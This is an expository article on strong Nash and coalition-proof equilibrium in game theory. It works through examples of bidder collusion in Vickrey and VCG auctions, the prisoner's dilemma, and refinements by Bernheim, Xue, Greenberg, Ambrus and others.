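# Strong Nash and coalition-proof equilibrium in mechanism design and in markets with intermediaries

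## What a market mechanism is, and why checking one participant at a time is not enough

Strong Nash equilibrium and coalition-proof Nash equilibrium come from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what other people do. Both describe arrangements that survive when participants act in groups. Robert Aumann proposed the first in 1959, and *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) introduced the second. Economists apply them to auctions and other markets with explicit rules. The usual test of such rules is whether any one participant could do better by behaving differently, but in some well-known designs that pass this test, two participants can do better by acting together.

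### Games and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of one strategy per player, called a profile. A strategy is a full plan of action. In a sealed-bid auction, a strategy is a rule for choosing a bid based on what the item is worth to the bidder, and the payoff is the value of whatever the bidder wins minus the price.

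The standard test of a profile goes back to the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, took each player in turn, kept everyone else's strategy as it was, and asked whether that player had anything better to do. If nobody has, the profile is a Nash equilibrium. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, provided players may pick among their strategies at random. In symbols, write $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff, $s_i$ for that player's strategy and $s_{-i}$ for everybody else's. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if

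$$u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge u_i(s_i', s_{-i})$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative $s_i'$. Only one strategy differs between the left side and the right.

A strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the other players do, so the inequality must hold for every possible $s_{-i}$, not just the one in the profile. A player with a dominant strategy doesn't need to guess what the others will do.

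### Mechanisms, intermediaries and resale

A mechanism is the set of rules that turns participants' reports or bids into an allocation and payments. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea in 1960. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the economics prize Hurwicz shared, compares a mechanism to a machine that collects people's messages and applies a rule the designer wrote beforehand, which assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages.

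Participants have private information, which they can misreport. A seller does not know what an item is worth to each bidder, and a town council does not know how much each resident would pay for a bridge. To address this, Hurwicz looked for incentive-compatible mechanisms, in which honest reporting is a dominant strategy for each participant. Economists also use a weaker version, which requires only that honesty be each participant's best choice on average when the others are honest. Both conditions apply to each participant separately.

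Many markets also have an intermediary, which *Market Microstructure and Intermediation* (Spulber, 1996) defines as an agent that buys from suppliers to resell, or that helps buyers and sellers meet and trade. Wholesalers, retailers and financial firms all qualify, and they typically set their own prices. Resale can also happen without a specialist, when the winner of an auction resells the item to a losing bidder. The possibility of resale alone can change how people bid. *Collusion via Resale* (Garratt, Tröger and Zheng, 2009) constructs equilibria of an ordinary ascending auction in which one bidder sometimes wins unopposed and then shares the gain by selling to the others, even though nobody has committed to anything in advance.

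### The Vickrey auction

William Vickrey described the best-known incentive-compatible auction in 1961. With one item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bids of 10 and 8 lead to a price of 8. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves later developed the same idea for public projects, and the general version carries all three names, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, or VCG. Bidders report a value for every package they might want, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each winner then pays the loss that its presence causes the others:

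*price for bidder n = (the best total the others could reach if n were absent) − (the total the others get with n present)*

Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give a short proof that reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy here. Bidder n's payoff is its true value for what it wins, minus that price. This equals n's true value, plus the others' reported value for what they get, minus the highest total reported value the others could reach without n. Bidder n can't affect the last term, and the auctioneer maximises the sum of the first two when n reports honestly, so lying can't increase n's payoff.

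The proof is correct, but the two terms that n cannot control depend on the other bidders' reports, and some of those bidders may be coordinating with n.

### Two losing bidders who win for free

Suppose a seller offers two identical items in a Vickrey auction. Bidder 1 values the pair at 10 but a single item at 0. Bidders 2 and 3 each want one item and value it at 3.

If everyone bids honestly, bidder 1 gets the pair, because that yields a total value of 10, while giving one item each to bidders 2 and 3 yields 3 + 3 = 6. Bidders 2 and 3 would get a total value of 6 if bidder 1 were absent and get 0 when bidder 1 is present, so bidder 1 pays 6 − 0 = 6. Bidder 1 gains 4, the seller receives 6, and bidders 2 and 3 get nothing and pay nothing.

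Now suppose bidders 2 and 3 each bid 10 for a single item, while bidder 1 still bids 10 for the pair. Bidders 2 and 3 win because their bids total 20. Without bidder 2, the best total would be 10, since the auctioneer could accept bidder 1's bid or bidder 3's but not both. With bidder 2, the others' winning bids also total 10, all from bidder 3. Bidder 2's price is the difference, 10 − 10 = 0, and bidder 3's price is 0 by the same calculation. Each gets an item worth 3 for free, the seller earns nothing, and the total value the auction creates falls from 10 to 6.

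The table gives the payoffs to bidders 2 and 3, in that order, when bidder 1 bids 10 for the pair.

| | Bidder 3 bids 3 | Bidder 3 bids 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 2 bids 3** | 0, 0 | 3, −4 |
| **Bidder 2 bids 10** | −4, 3 | 3, 3 |

Honest bidding is a dominant strategy. Whichever column bidder 3 picks, bidder 2 does at least as well by bidding 3 as by bidding 10. If bidder 2 alone overbids, he pays 10 − 3 = 7 for an item worth 3 to him, and bidder 3 gets the other item for free. So no bidder gains by moving away from the top left corner on their own.

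No bidder gains by deviating alone from the bottom right corner either. If bidder 2 returns to bidding 3, the single bids total 13, and bidder 2 still wins at a price of 0. Bidder 1 would have to bid more than 20 to win, and would then pay 20 for a pair worth 10. So both corners are Nash equilibria, and bidders 2 and 3 are each better off by 3 in the bottom right one.

In game theory, a coalition is any group of players, including a single player or all of them. A joint deviation is a change of strategy by all of a coalition's members while everyone outside it plays as before. The proof that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy compares profiles that differ in one bidder's report. The two corners differ in two reports, so the proof does not apply to the choice between them. Bidders 2 and 3 can move from one corner to the other by agreeing over the phone, without a contract or a payment.

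Bidders 2 and 3 need to know very little about bidder 1 to coordinate their bids profitably. If bidder 1 had bid 18, bids of 10 each would have made them pay 8 each, more than the items are worth to them. But if they each bid 1,000, they pay nothing as long as bidder 1 bids no more than 1,000. They do need to trust each other. If bidder 3 promises to bid 10 and then bids 3, bidder 2 loses 4 and bidder 3 loses nothing. Bidder 3 also gains nothing by breaking the promise. The formal group tests address whether an agreement should count as stable when a member is indifferent to breaking it.

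### How far the problem reaches

Ausubel and Milgrom use an example of the same form, with spectrum licences. One bidder will pay 2 billion dollars for a pair of licences, and each of two others values a single licence at half a billion. The small bidders should lose, because their values add up to only 1 billion. But if each bids 2 billion, they win and pay nothing. Ausubel and Milgrom add that one company could do the same by bidding under two names, if the auctioneer cannot verify identities. They count this weakness, together with the low revenue, among the reasons why hardly anyone uses the general Vickrey design.

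Items are substitutes for a bidder if a rise in the price of one never reduces the bidder's demand for another. Bidder 1 violates this condition because a high enough price on one item makes the other useless. Ausubel and Milgrom also proved that if bidders may have any additive values (each item worth a fixed amount, whatever else the bidder wins), joint deviations by losing bidders are never profitable exactly when every possible bidder treats the items as substitutes. Suppose instead that bidder 1 values each item separately at 5, and bidders 2 and 3 again bid 10. The others would get 15 without bidder 2 and get 10 with bidder 2. The scheme fails because bidder 2 pays the difference, 5, for an item worth 3.

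The result covers only losing bidders. Winners can still collude, even when the items are substitutes and the bidders can't pay each other. For example, suppose two bidders compete for two items, and each values a first item at 10 and a second at 8. If both bid honestly, each wins one item at a price of 18 − 10 = 8, for a payoff of 2. If both pretend to have no use for a second item, each still wins one, but the price falls to 0 and the payoff rises to 10. Again, neither gains by being the only one to return to honest bidding.

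Procurement auctions have the same problem. In an example from *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (Karaca, Sessa and colleagues, 2018), a grid operator has to buy 800 megawatts. Bidders 1 and 2 can supply 400 each, at costs of 100 and 400 dollars, and bidder 3 can supply all 800 for 600 dollars. If all three bid their true costs under the VCG rule, bidders 1 and 2 win and receive 200 and 500 dollars. If bidders 1 and 2 both bid zero, they receive 600 each, so the operator pays 1,200 dollars for power that bidder 3 would have supplied for 600. Each bidder's lower bid raises only the other's payment. Bidder 1's cut of 100 dollars adds 100 to bidder 2's payment, and bidder 2's cut of 400 adds 400 to bidder 1's.

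Joint misreporting is also a problem outside auctions. Under the simplest rule that Clarke and Groves devised for public projects, a council builds a bridge if the residents' reported values total more than its cost. It then charges each resident the cost minus everyone else's reported value. Suppose the bridge costs 10 and two residents value it at 3 each. Honest reports total 6, so the council does not build. If both report 10, the council builds, and each pays 10 − 10 = 0. Taxpayers then pay 10 for a bridge worth 6 to the residents.

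### Why economists relied on the individual test, and when it suffices

Graham and Marshall (1987) observed that nearly all theoretical work on auctions assumed that bidders act separately, even though allegations of collusion were widespread. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) makes a similar criticism, that much of the theory designs auctions to make bidders bid truthfully but relies on someone else to enforce rules against collusion.

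Mechanism designers have some reason to check only individual incentives if the law deals with collusion, and bid-rigging is illegal in many places. Chen, Micali and Valiant argue in *Robustly Leveraging Collusion in Combinatorial Auctions* that this arrangement is breaking down, because it is unclear which country has jurisdiction over an internet auction and auctioneers can no longer credibly stop bidders from talking to each other. Their argument seems even stronger for schemes like the one above, in which the colluders sign nothing and transfer nothing, leaving less evidence for investigators to find.

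In some settings, checking one participant at a time is enough. A rule is group strategy-proof if no group can benefit by jointly misreporting its preferences. *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2010) gives conditions under which every rule that is safe against individuals is also safe against groups. *Group Strategy-Proofness in private good economies* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2016) identifies a common structure behind many such cases, including rules for matching, house allocation and some auctions. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes another case, from a 2003 monograph by Goubko, in which certain rules divide a resource by priority and every Nash equilibrium is also a strong one if participants can transfer neither the resource nor their gains.

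Whether every member of a group gains from colluding can depend on whether they can pay each other. In a one-item Vickrey auction with two bidders whose values are 10 and 8, the second bidder can bid zero and save the winner 8, but gains nothing by doing so. If the winner pays the second bidder 3 afterwards, both gain. Graham and Marshall studied bidding rings of this kind and found that a ring profits only if it includes the two bidders with the highest values.

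Transfers of goods have a similar effect on an even simpler mechanism, the fixed take-it-or-leave-it price. No individual gains by lying about whether they want to buy at a posted price. But *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) shows that when there are fewer items than takers and the seller draws lots, colluders can gain by having members who do not want the item at that price enter the draw and pass on whatever they win. Checking one participant at a time is therefore enough in some markets, but establishing which ones requires a separate argument about preferences and transfers.

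To check whether groups of participants can gain by deviating together, an analyst has to decide which joint deviations count and what a group can do, such as whether its members can sign contracts or pay one another. The model also has to include resale as a possible move and intermediaries as players. The computation is heavy because each extra participant roughly doubles the number of possible groups. The analyst then has to compare the predictions with what people do in laboratories and in actual markets.

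## The two tests for groups: strong Nash and coalition-proof equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Aumann extended this requirement to groups in 1959. In his strong Nash equilibrium, no coalition can make all its members better off by any joint change of strategies. Bernheim and colleagues thought this test counted too many joint changes, because players who can talk but can't make binding agreements may agree to a change that some of them would then break. Their 1987 test, coalition-proof equilibrium, counts only agreements that the members would keep.

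### Strong Nash equilibrium

Write $S$ for a coalition, $s_S$ for its members' strategies in a profile $s$, and $s_{-S}$ for everybody else's. The profile is a strong Nash equilibrium if no coalition $S$ has an alternative $t_S$ with

$$u_i(t_S, s_{-S}) > u_i(s_S, s_{-S}) \quad \text{for every } i \in S.$$

As in Nash's inequality, the outsiders' strategies are the same on both sides. A coalition may have just one member, so every strong Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. A coalition may also include everybody, so no other profile can make all the players better off.

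In the two-item Vickrey auction, honest bidding is a dominant strategy for every bidder, but it isn't a strong Nash equilibrium, because bidders 2 and 3 both gain when they overbid together. The profile in which they overbid is a strong Nash equilibrium. Neither of them can do better than getting an item for free, so no coalition that includes one of them can make all its members better off, and bidder 1 alone can't profitably outbid them.

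The inequality is strict, so every member of the coalition has to gain. A weaker version requires only that at least one member gains and none loses, so more deviations count and fewer profiles pass. Honest bidding in the one-item Vickrey auction passes the strict version and fails the weak one, because the loser can save the winner money by bidding zero but gains nothing by it.

Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, argue against the weak version because a coalition has no clear reason to form if only some of its members benefit. They concede that the strict version can also go too far, since a player whose payoff never changes could never join a deviation. Both Aumann and Bernheim et al. used the strict version. The choice matters much less when members can pay each other.

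The two versions are the same for a coalition of one, since both require its only member to gain strictly from deviating. The agreement between bidders 2 and 3 is therefore stable under both, even though each bidder is indifferent between keeping and breaking it. Counting it as stable seems a little too lenient.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Many games have no strong Nash equilibrium. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D).

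| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does (2 instead of 1 if the other cooperates, 0 instead of −1 if the other defects), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But if both switch to cooperating, each gets 1 instead of 0, so mutual defection is not a strong Nash equilibrium. Since a strong Nash equilibrium must also be a Nash equilibrium, the game has none.

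Aumann himself was interested in games that the same players repeat forever, where a player's payoff is the average over all rounds. In *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960) he calls a profile of the one-round game acceptable if, for any coalition, the remaining players can stop its members from all getting more. He had proved that the strong equilibria of the infinitely repeated game have exactly the payoffs of these acceptable profiles. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is acceptable. If one player defects, the other can defect too and hold him to 0, and the two players can't both get more than 1. So the repeated game, where outsiders have time to react to a deviation, has a strong equilibrium with the cooperative payoffs, though the single round has none.

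### The objection, and the recursive definition

Suppose the two players in the single-round game meet beforehand and agree to cooperate. The agreement is not binding, and each player can get 2 instead of 1 by defecting while the other cooperates. Moreno and Wooders object that, because both players have an incentive to break this agreement, it should not undermine an agreement to defect.

Xue (1996), in *Coalitional Stability in Strategic Situations*, argues that strong Nash equilibrium is hard to motivate because it implicitly assumes binding agreements inside the deviating group. If players could sign binding contracts, they could sign one to cooperate, and there would be no reason to restrict attention to Nash equilibria. Still, a profile that passes the strong test is safe against more deviations than the players could really carry out, so passing is good news for a designer. Failing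 is harder to interpret, because the players may not be able to carry out the deviation that breaks the profile.

Bernheim and colleagues therefore required that a deviation meet the same standard as the agreement it breaks. The definition refers to itself, and the way to use it is to start with the smallest coalitions and work up:

1. Every deviation by a single player is self-enforcing, because no smaller group is left to break it.
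2. For a pair, keep everyone else's strategy as it is and go through the pair's joint deviations. Discard any from which one of the two could gain by changing again alone.
3. For a group of three, discard any joint deviation from which one member could gain alone, or from which two members could both gain by a further deviation that would itself survive step 2.
4. Continue up to the coalition of all players. The profile is a coalition-proof Nash equilibrium if no surviving deviation, at any size, makes every member of its coalition better off.

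Write $D(s,S)$ for everything coalition $S$ can bring about from $s$ while the others stay put, and $E(s,S)$ for the self-enforcing part of it. Then $E(s,\{i\}) = D(s,\{i\})$, and for larger coalitions

$$E(s,S) = \{\, t \in D(s,S) : \text{no smaller } R \subset S \text{ has a } t' \in E(t,R) \text{ with } u_i(t') > u_i(t) \text{ for all } i \in R \,\}.$$

Step 3 starts from the new profile $t$, so the analyst has to repeat the pair check with different strategies held fixed. These nested checks require a lot of computation in large games.

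Moreno and Wooders use this form. Bernheim and colleagues' definition is slightly different. They call a profile self-enforcing if every smaller coalition's part of it is coalition-proof in the game that remains when the other players' strategies are fixed. A self-enforcing profile is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing profile is better for everyone. Moreno and Wooders proved that the two definitions give the same equilibria.

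In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection passes step 1 because neither player gains by deviating alone. In step 2, the pair's only attractive deviation is to mutual cooperation, which is ruled out because either player could then raise their payoff from 1 to 2 by defecting. Mutual defection is therefore coalition-proof. In the two-item Vickrey auction, however, the plan of bidders 2 and 3 survives step 2 because neither gains by returning to an honest bid, so honest bidding fails this test too. Requiring deviations to be self-enforcing protects an equilibrium only if the colluders have a reason to cheat each other.

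### One system behind both concepts

Greenberg (1989), in *Deriving strong and coalition-proof nash equilibria from an abstract system*, derived both concepts from a single structure. Its elements are pairs $(S, x)$, in which a coalition $S$ is considering a strategy profile $x$. A pair $(T, y)$ dominates $(S, x)$ if $T$ is all or part of $S$, $y$ differs from $x$ only in the strategies of $T$'s members, and every member of $T$ prefers $y$.

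The core of the system consists of the pairs that no other pair dominates. A profile $x$ is a strong Nash equilibrium if the pair consisting of the set of all players and $x$ belongs to the core. Greenberg obtained the coalition-proof equilibria from the stable set, an older idea of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A stable set $K$ is a collection of pairs in which no member dominates another and every pair outside $K$ is dominated by some member. A profile $x$ is coalition-proof if the pair consisting of the set of all players and $x$ belongs to $K$.

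The prisoner's dilemma shows how the core and $K$ differ. The pair ({1, 2}, both cooperate) dominates ({1, 2}, both defect), so mutual defection is outside the core. But player 1 alone prefers to defect while player 2 cooperates. Nothing dominates that one-player objection, so it belongs to $K$. It dominates ({1, 2}, both cooperate), which is therefore outside $K$. Nothing in $K$ then dominates mutual defection, so mutual defection belongs to $K$. Even an objection that is not credible removes a profile from the core, but only an objection in $K$ can remove a profile from $K$. Greenberg traced the difference to whether the players can make credible counter-threats when they negotiate.

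Greenberg's version also has the advantage of working for any number of players, while the recursive definition builds up from one player and so needs a finite number. According to Chakravorti and Kahn (1991), in *Universal Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, the original reason for seeking a definition without recursion was to cover games that are not finite.

### Outsiders who never respond

The recursion contains an assumption that is easy to overlook. After a coalition deviates, only its own members may deviate again. In Greenberg's system this is the condition that $T$ be all or part of $S$. Xue (1999), in *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium*, illustrates the problem with a three-player game. Player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses A or B. The payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are, in that order:

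| | L and A | R and A | L and B | R and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 4, 1 |

If players don't randomise, the game has two Nash equilibria, (U, L, A) and (D, R, B).

No single player gains by moving from (U, L, A). But players 1 and 2 can move together to (D, R, A), where each gets 3 instead of 2. This deviation survives step 2, since player 1 would drop to 1 by going back to U and player 2 would drop to 0 by going back to L. So (U, L, A) is not coalition-proof.

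At (D, R, B) player 2 gets 4 and player 3 gets 1, the highest payoff each can get in the game, so no coalition that includes either of them can make all its members better off. Player 1 would fall from 1 to 0 by deviating alone. So (D, R, B) is a strong Nash equilibrium, and therefore coalition-proof.

The deviation that ruled out (U, L, A) leads to (D, R, A), where player 3 gets 0 and could get 1 by switching to B. That switch would lead to (D, R, B), where player 1 gets 1, less than the 2 he started with. If player 1 foresees this, he won't join the deviation. But the recursion leaves out player 3's response because he isn't a member of the deviating pair, so the deviation still rules out (U, L, A).

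The game theorist Ehud Kalai had made the general complaint earlier, in a remark that Greenberg quoted and Chakravorti and Kahn took as their starting point. Kalai said that the analysis stops too soon, because members of a deviating coalition could also persuade outsiders to join them in a further deviation. Chakravorti and Kahn explain why Bernheim and colleagues might have left out deviations of this kind. When everyone moves at once, all players know the proposed equilibrium, but they don't see private agreements to depart from it. A defector who approaches an outsider knows what the deviating group had planned, but the outsider can't check it.

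This reply seems right for private talks before a single simultaneous move. Suppose all three players agree on (U, L, A), and then players 1 and 2 talk alone. Player 3 finds out about their deal only when the payoffs arrive, and by then players 1 and 2 have received 3 each. If player 3 suspects a deal, he plays B from the start, and the agreement on (U, L, A) never holds. Player 1 cannot credibly assure him that no side deal exists, because player 1 would profit from breaking that assurance.

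The objection is much stronger when deviations are public or when outsiders move later. Bidders in a sealed-bid auction usually can't see a rival's side deal in time to respond, but a shop that posts a lower price can expect the shop across the road to notice.

Lacker and Weinberg describe the same choice in their work on cooperative equilibria in credit markets. They considered only reactions inside a breakaway group, whereas earlier writers required the group to survive the reactions of the people it left behind.

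### Proposed remedies

Xue replaces private talks with open negotiation. Any coalition may announce that it will change its strategies if the others stick to theirs, any other coalition may then object to the new profile, and so on until nobody wants to object. The players look ahead to where the chain will end, and it has to end at a Nash equilibrium, since nothing binds them afterwards. A Nash equilibrium is negotiation-proof if no coalition can start a chain that leads to another negotiation-proof equilibrium that every member of the coalition prefers. Both equilibria of the three-player game are negotiation-proof. The equilibrium (U, L, A) survives because player 1 will not start a chain that ends at (D, R, B).

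Foresight can also rule out equilibria that pass the older tests. In another of Xue's examples, all three players get 2 at (U, L, A), which is a strong Nash equilibrium. Players 1 and 2 can move to (D, R, A), where they still get 2 each and player 3 gets 0. Since neither of them gains directly, the move does not count as a profitable deviation under Aumann's test. But player 3 will then switch from A to B to get 1, and at (D, R, B) players 1 and 2 get 3 and 4, so they deviate to provoke his switch. A strong Nash equilibrium is therefore safe against every coalition only if the outsiders keep their strategies fixed.

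The same blind spot exists within the deviating group. In a game that Xue takes from Michael Chwe, the only coalition-proof equilibrium gives every player 2. Players 1 and 2 could move together to a profile that gives them 3 each. The recursion rules this out because player 1 could then change again and get 4. But player 2 would also get 4, so the prospect of that change should encourage them. A better reason for caution is that player 2 could then change too, and get 5 while player 1 gets 0. The recursion does not consider this last move, because player 2 does not belong to the coalition that consists of player 1. Xue's test selects the same equilibrium, because negotiations would eventually lead back to it.

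Chakravorti and Kahn assume that side agreements are secret and that defectors can recruit outsiders. A recruit can't observe what the deviating group had planned, so he joins only if, whatever the others might be doing, the defectors would want the new deal only when he would benefit too. Except in games with coincidental ties in the payoffs, the resulting "universal" coalition-proof equilibria are all Nash equilibria. They include every strong Nash equilibrium. Neither the universal nor the ordinary definition of coalition-proofness implies the other.

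Remedies based on fully public objections have a different drawback. Greenberg's version lets any coalition respond to any other, and Chakravorti and Kahn show that a strategy profile can pass this test without being a Nash equilibrium. In their two-player example, each player could gain by deviating alone but doesn't, because the other would respond. If the players then move once and simultaneously, neither can respond in time, so the outcome needs a binding contract. Ismail's *The strategy of conflict and cooperation* (2018) makes coalition formation part of the game and requires stability against every credible deviation, by one player or several.

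Ambrus (2006), in *Coalitional Rationalizability*, raises a separate problem with the recursion. In a game with three players and three strategies each, the only coalition-proof equilibrium has everyone playing their third strategy. All three players would be better off if they all kept to their first two strategies, whichever of the two each played. The equilibrium passes only because the game restricted to those first two strategies has no coalition-proof equilibrium, so the players have no self-enforcing way to move there. Ambrus concludes that a coalition-proof prediction is trustworthy only if coalition-proof equilibria also exist in every restricted version of the game.

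His alternative lets a coalition agree to avoid certain strategies without settling exactly what to play. For example, suppose three voters face a status quo that changes only if two of them turn up and vote for the same option, A or B. Turning up is slightly inconvenient. Voters 1 and 2 like A best, and voter 3 likes it least. The status quo, A and B can each result from a Nash equilibrium. But voter 3 will never turn up to vote for A, so voters 1 and 2 can't do better than both voting for A. They rule out their other strategies, and voter 3 stays at home. This result is also a strong Nash equilibrium, and Ambrus proves that his procedure never eliminates one. He also proves that it always leaves every player at least one strategy, whereas some games have no strong Nash or coalition-proof equilibrium. But it sometimes predicts only a range of possible strategies.

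### Games with two players

With two players, the recursion stops after step 2, and a joint deviation is self-enforcing exactly when it leads to a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is therefore coalition-proof exactly when no other Nash equilibrium is strictly better for both players. Moreno and Wooders state this for a version in which players can act on a shared random signal, and for ordinary strategies it follows from the definition by Bernheim and colleagues. Since every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, every finite two-player game has a coalition-proof one.

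The shortcut fails with three players. In Xue's game, neither Nash equilibrium is better than the other for everyone, because player 1 prefers (U, L, A) and player 2 prefers (D, R, B). Someone who used the shortcut would accept both equilibria and miss the deal between players 1 and 2.

### Games played in stages

Players who move more than once can talk again between moves. For these games, Bernheim and colleagues defined a perfectly coalition-proof equilibrium, which applies the recursion to the number of stages as well as the number of players. After any history of play, the players' plans for the rest of the game must themselves be perfectly coalition-proof in that remaining game. The plans must also survive deviations by smaller coalitions. The equilibria are the plans that meet both conditions and for which no other such plan is better for everyone.

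The following two-player game, which Xue takes from Bernheim and colleagues, shows what this adds. The players play it twice, and each adds up their own payoffs from the two rounds.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 6, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a single round, the Nash equilibria without randomising are (M, C), which gives each player 4, and (D, R), which gives each player 2. Over two rounds, the players can do better by agreeing to play (U, L) first, then (M, C) if both kept to the plan, or (D, R) as punishment if either did not. Keeping to the plan gives each player 5 + 4 = 9. Player 1 could get 6 in the first round by playing M, but would then get 2 in the second, for a total of 8.

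The threat depends on both players carrying out a punishment that hurts them both. After player 1 has cheated, they can talk, and both prefer (M, C) to (D, R). If they switch, player 1 gets 6 + 4 = 10. A perfectly coalition-proof plan therefore has to end in (M, C) whatever happened in the first round. The first round then has no effect on the second, so the players can't do better than (M, C) in both rounds, for a total of 8 each, which is 1 less than they could get if they couldn't talk again.

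Xue doubts that players will always be so ready to forgive. The argument requires a player who is about to cheat to be certain that the victim will renegotiate. With these payoffs, the cheat gets 10 if the victim renegotiates and 8 if not, against 9 for keeping the agreement, so cheating is worth it only if the chance of renegotiation is above one half.

*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) applies the two coalition-proof concepts to problems including quantity competition among oligopolists, entry deterrence by established firms, and cooperation in games with a known end. *Conventions and Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2019) returns to Aumann's question for games without an end, with coalitions that cannot commit to their later behaviour. If everyone sees all actions, the threat of future reactions can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each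 player strictly more than the minimum the others could hold that player to. If players can also pay each other in secret, each coalition can secure a minimum for itself, and the range of sustainable payoffs may shrink.

### When a coalition-proof equilibrium exists

Some games with three or more players have no coalition-proof equilibrium, but Moreno and Wooders give a condition, based on strict dominance, that guarantees one. A strategy is strictly dominated if some alternative, possibly a random mix of strategies, gives the player a higher payoff whatever the others do. Deleting all such strategies may leave others strictly dominated in the smaller game, so the procedure repeats until none remain. A profile of surviving strategies is coalition-proof if it gives every player at least as high a payoff as any other profile of surviving strategies.

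To see why, suppose a coalition of two or more deviates to a plan that uses some deleted strategies. The member whose strategy was deleted earliest would gain by switching to the better alternative, because everyone else is playing something that was still available in that round. The plan is therefore not self-enforcing. So every self-enforcing plan by a group uses only surviving strategies, and among those the group can't find anything better for all its members. A player acting alone can't gain by deviating either, because anyone who could gain from a deleted strategy could also gain from a surviving one.

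In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection survives the deletion of strictly dominated strategies, so the condition holds trivially, as it does in any game where the deletions leave a single profile. Xue's three-player game has no strictly dominated strategies and no profile that is best for every player, yet (D, R, B) is coalition-proof, so the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary. It is also hard to meet when the players' interests conflict, as they do in most auctions.

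In *Coalition-Proofness and Correlation with Arbitrary Communication Possibilities* (1996), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts identify two cases in which a game with strategic complementarities is guaranteed to have a coalition-proof equilibrium. In these games, a higher choice by one player makes a higher choice more attractive to the others, as in price competition where a firm gains from raising its price when its rivals raise theirs. If the game has only one Nash equilibrium, that equilibrium is coalition-proof. If each player benefits when the others choose higher, the highest Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof, and if each player benefits when the others choose lower, the lowest one is. Moreno and Wooders note that, for finite games, these results follow from their own.

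In both sets of results, whenever a coalition can improve on the equilibrium, a single member can gain by breaking the new agreement, so the equilibrium is coalition-proof regardless of the longer chains of deviations in the recursion. But the members who break agreements act in their own interest, which may not be the public's. When competing firms each gain from their rivals' higher prices, the results of Milgrom and Roberts select the Nash equilibrium with the highest prices, because the customers who pay them are not players in the game.

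## Deciding what a group of participants can do

An analyst testing for strong Nash or coalition-proof equilibrium must first list the joint deviations open to each group. These depend on whether the members can pay each other, see a common signal or trust what the others tell them. The same small auction can pass or fail either test depending on what the analyst assumes about these abilities.

A seller offers one item in a sealed-bid second-price auction. Bidder 1 values it at 10, bidder 2 at 8 and bidder 3 at 3. If everyone bids honestly, bidder 1 wins and pays 8, so the bidders' payoffs are 2, 0 and 0. If two bids tie, the auctioneer gives the item to the lower-numbered bidder.

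### Money

Suppose bidders 1 and 2 can agree on their bids but can't pay each other. No pair of non-random bids makes both better off, because bidder 2 gains only if he wins, and then bidder 1's payoff falls from 2 to 0. Adding bidder 3 to the group doesn't help, since there is still only one winner. So honest bidding is a strong Nash equilibrium as long as nobody randomises.

Now suppose bidder 1 can pay bidder 2. Bidder 2 bids 0, bidder 1 wins at a price of 3, and bidder 1 gives bidder 2 2 of the 7 he gains. Bidder 1 ends up with 5 and bidder 2 with 2, while the seller gets 3 instead of 8. Both bidders do better than they would by bidding honestly, so honest bidding is no longer a strong Nash equilibrium.

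Whether it also fails the coalition-proof test depends on when bidder 1 pays bidder 2. If bidder 1 pays in advance, bidder 2 gains nothing by returning to a bid of 8, because bidder 1 would still outbid him. If the payment is due afterwards, bidder 1 would rather keep the money, so the deal needs a side contract (a private agreement that fixes the members' bids and payments) or some other way to enforce the payment.

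The auction format matters too. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays his own bid, bidder 1 would have to bid only slightly more than 3 to get the full gain, and bidder 2 could then win the item by bidding slightly more. Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, show that a ring that can't control its members' bids can eliminate all competition among them at second-price auctions but not at first-price ones.

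### A shared random signal

Bidders 1 and 2 can also collude without paying each other if they toss a fair coin before the auction. The winner of the toss bids 100 and the other bids 0. The winner pays bidder 3's bid of 3, so bidder 1 expects (10 − 3)/2 = 3.5 and bidder 2 expects (8 − 3)/2 = 2.5. Neither gains by breaking the plan. The loser of the toss could win the auction only by bidding more than 100, and would then pay 100. Honest bidding therefore fails both tests.

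The bidders have to share the coin. Suppose instead that each randomizes privately, with bidder 1 bidding 0 with probability 1/10 and bidder 2 bidding 0 with probability 1/2. Both gain on average (bidder 1 expects 4.05 and bidder 2 expects 0.25), but bidder 1 would do better if he never bid 0. Every plan of this kind has the same flaw, because a bidder who bids low without knowing what the other will do sometimes misses an item he could have won at a profit.

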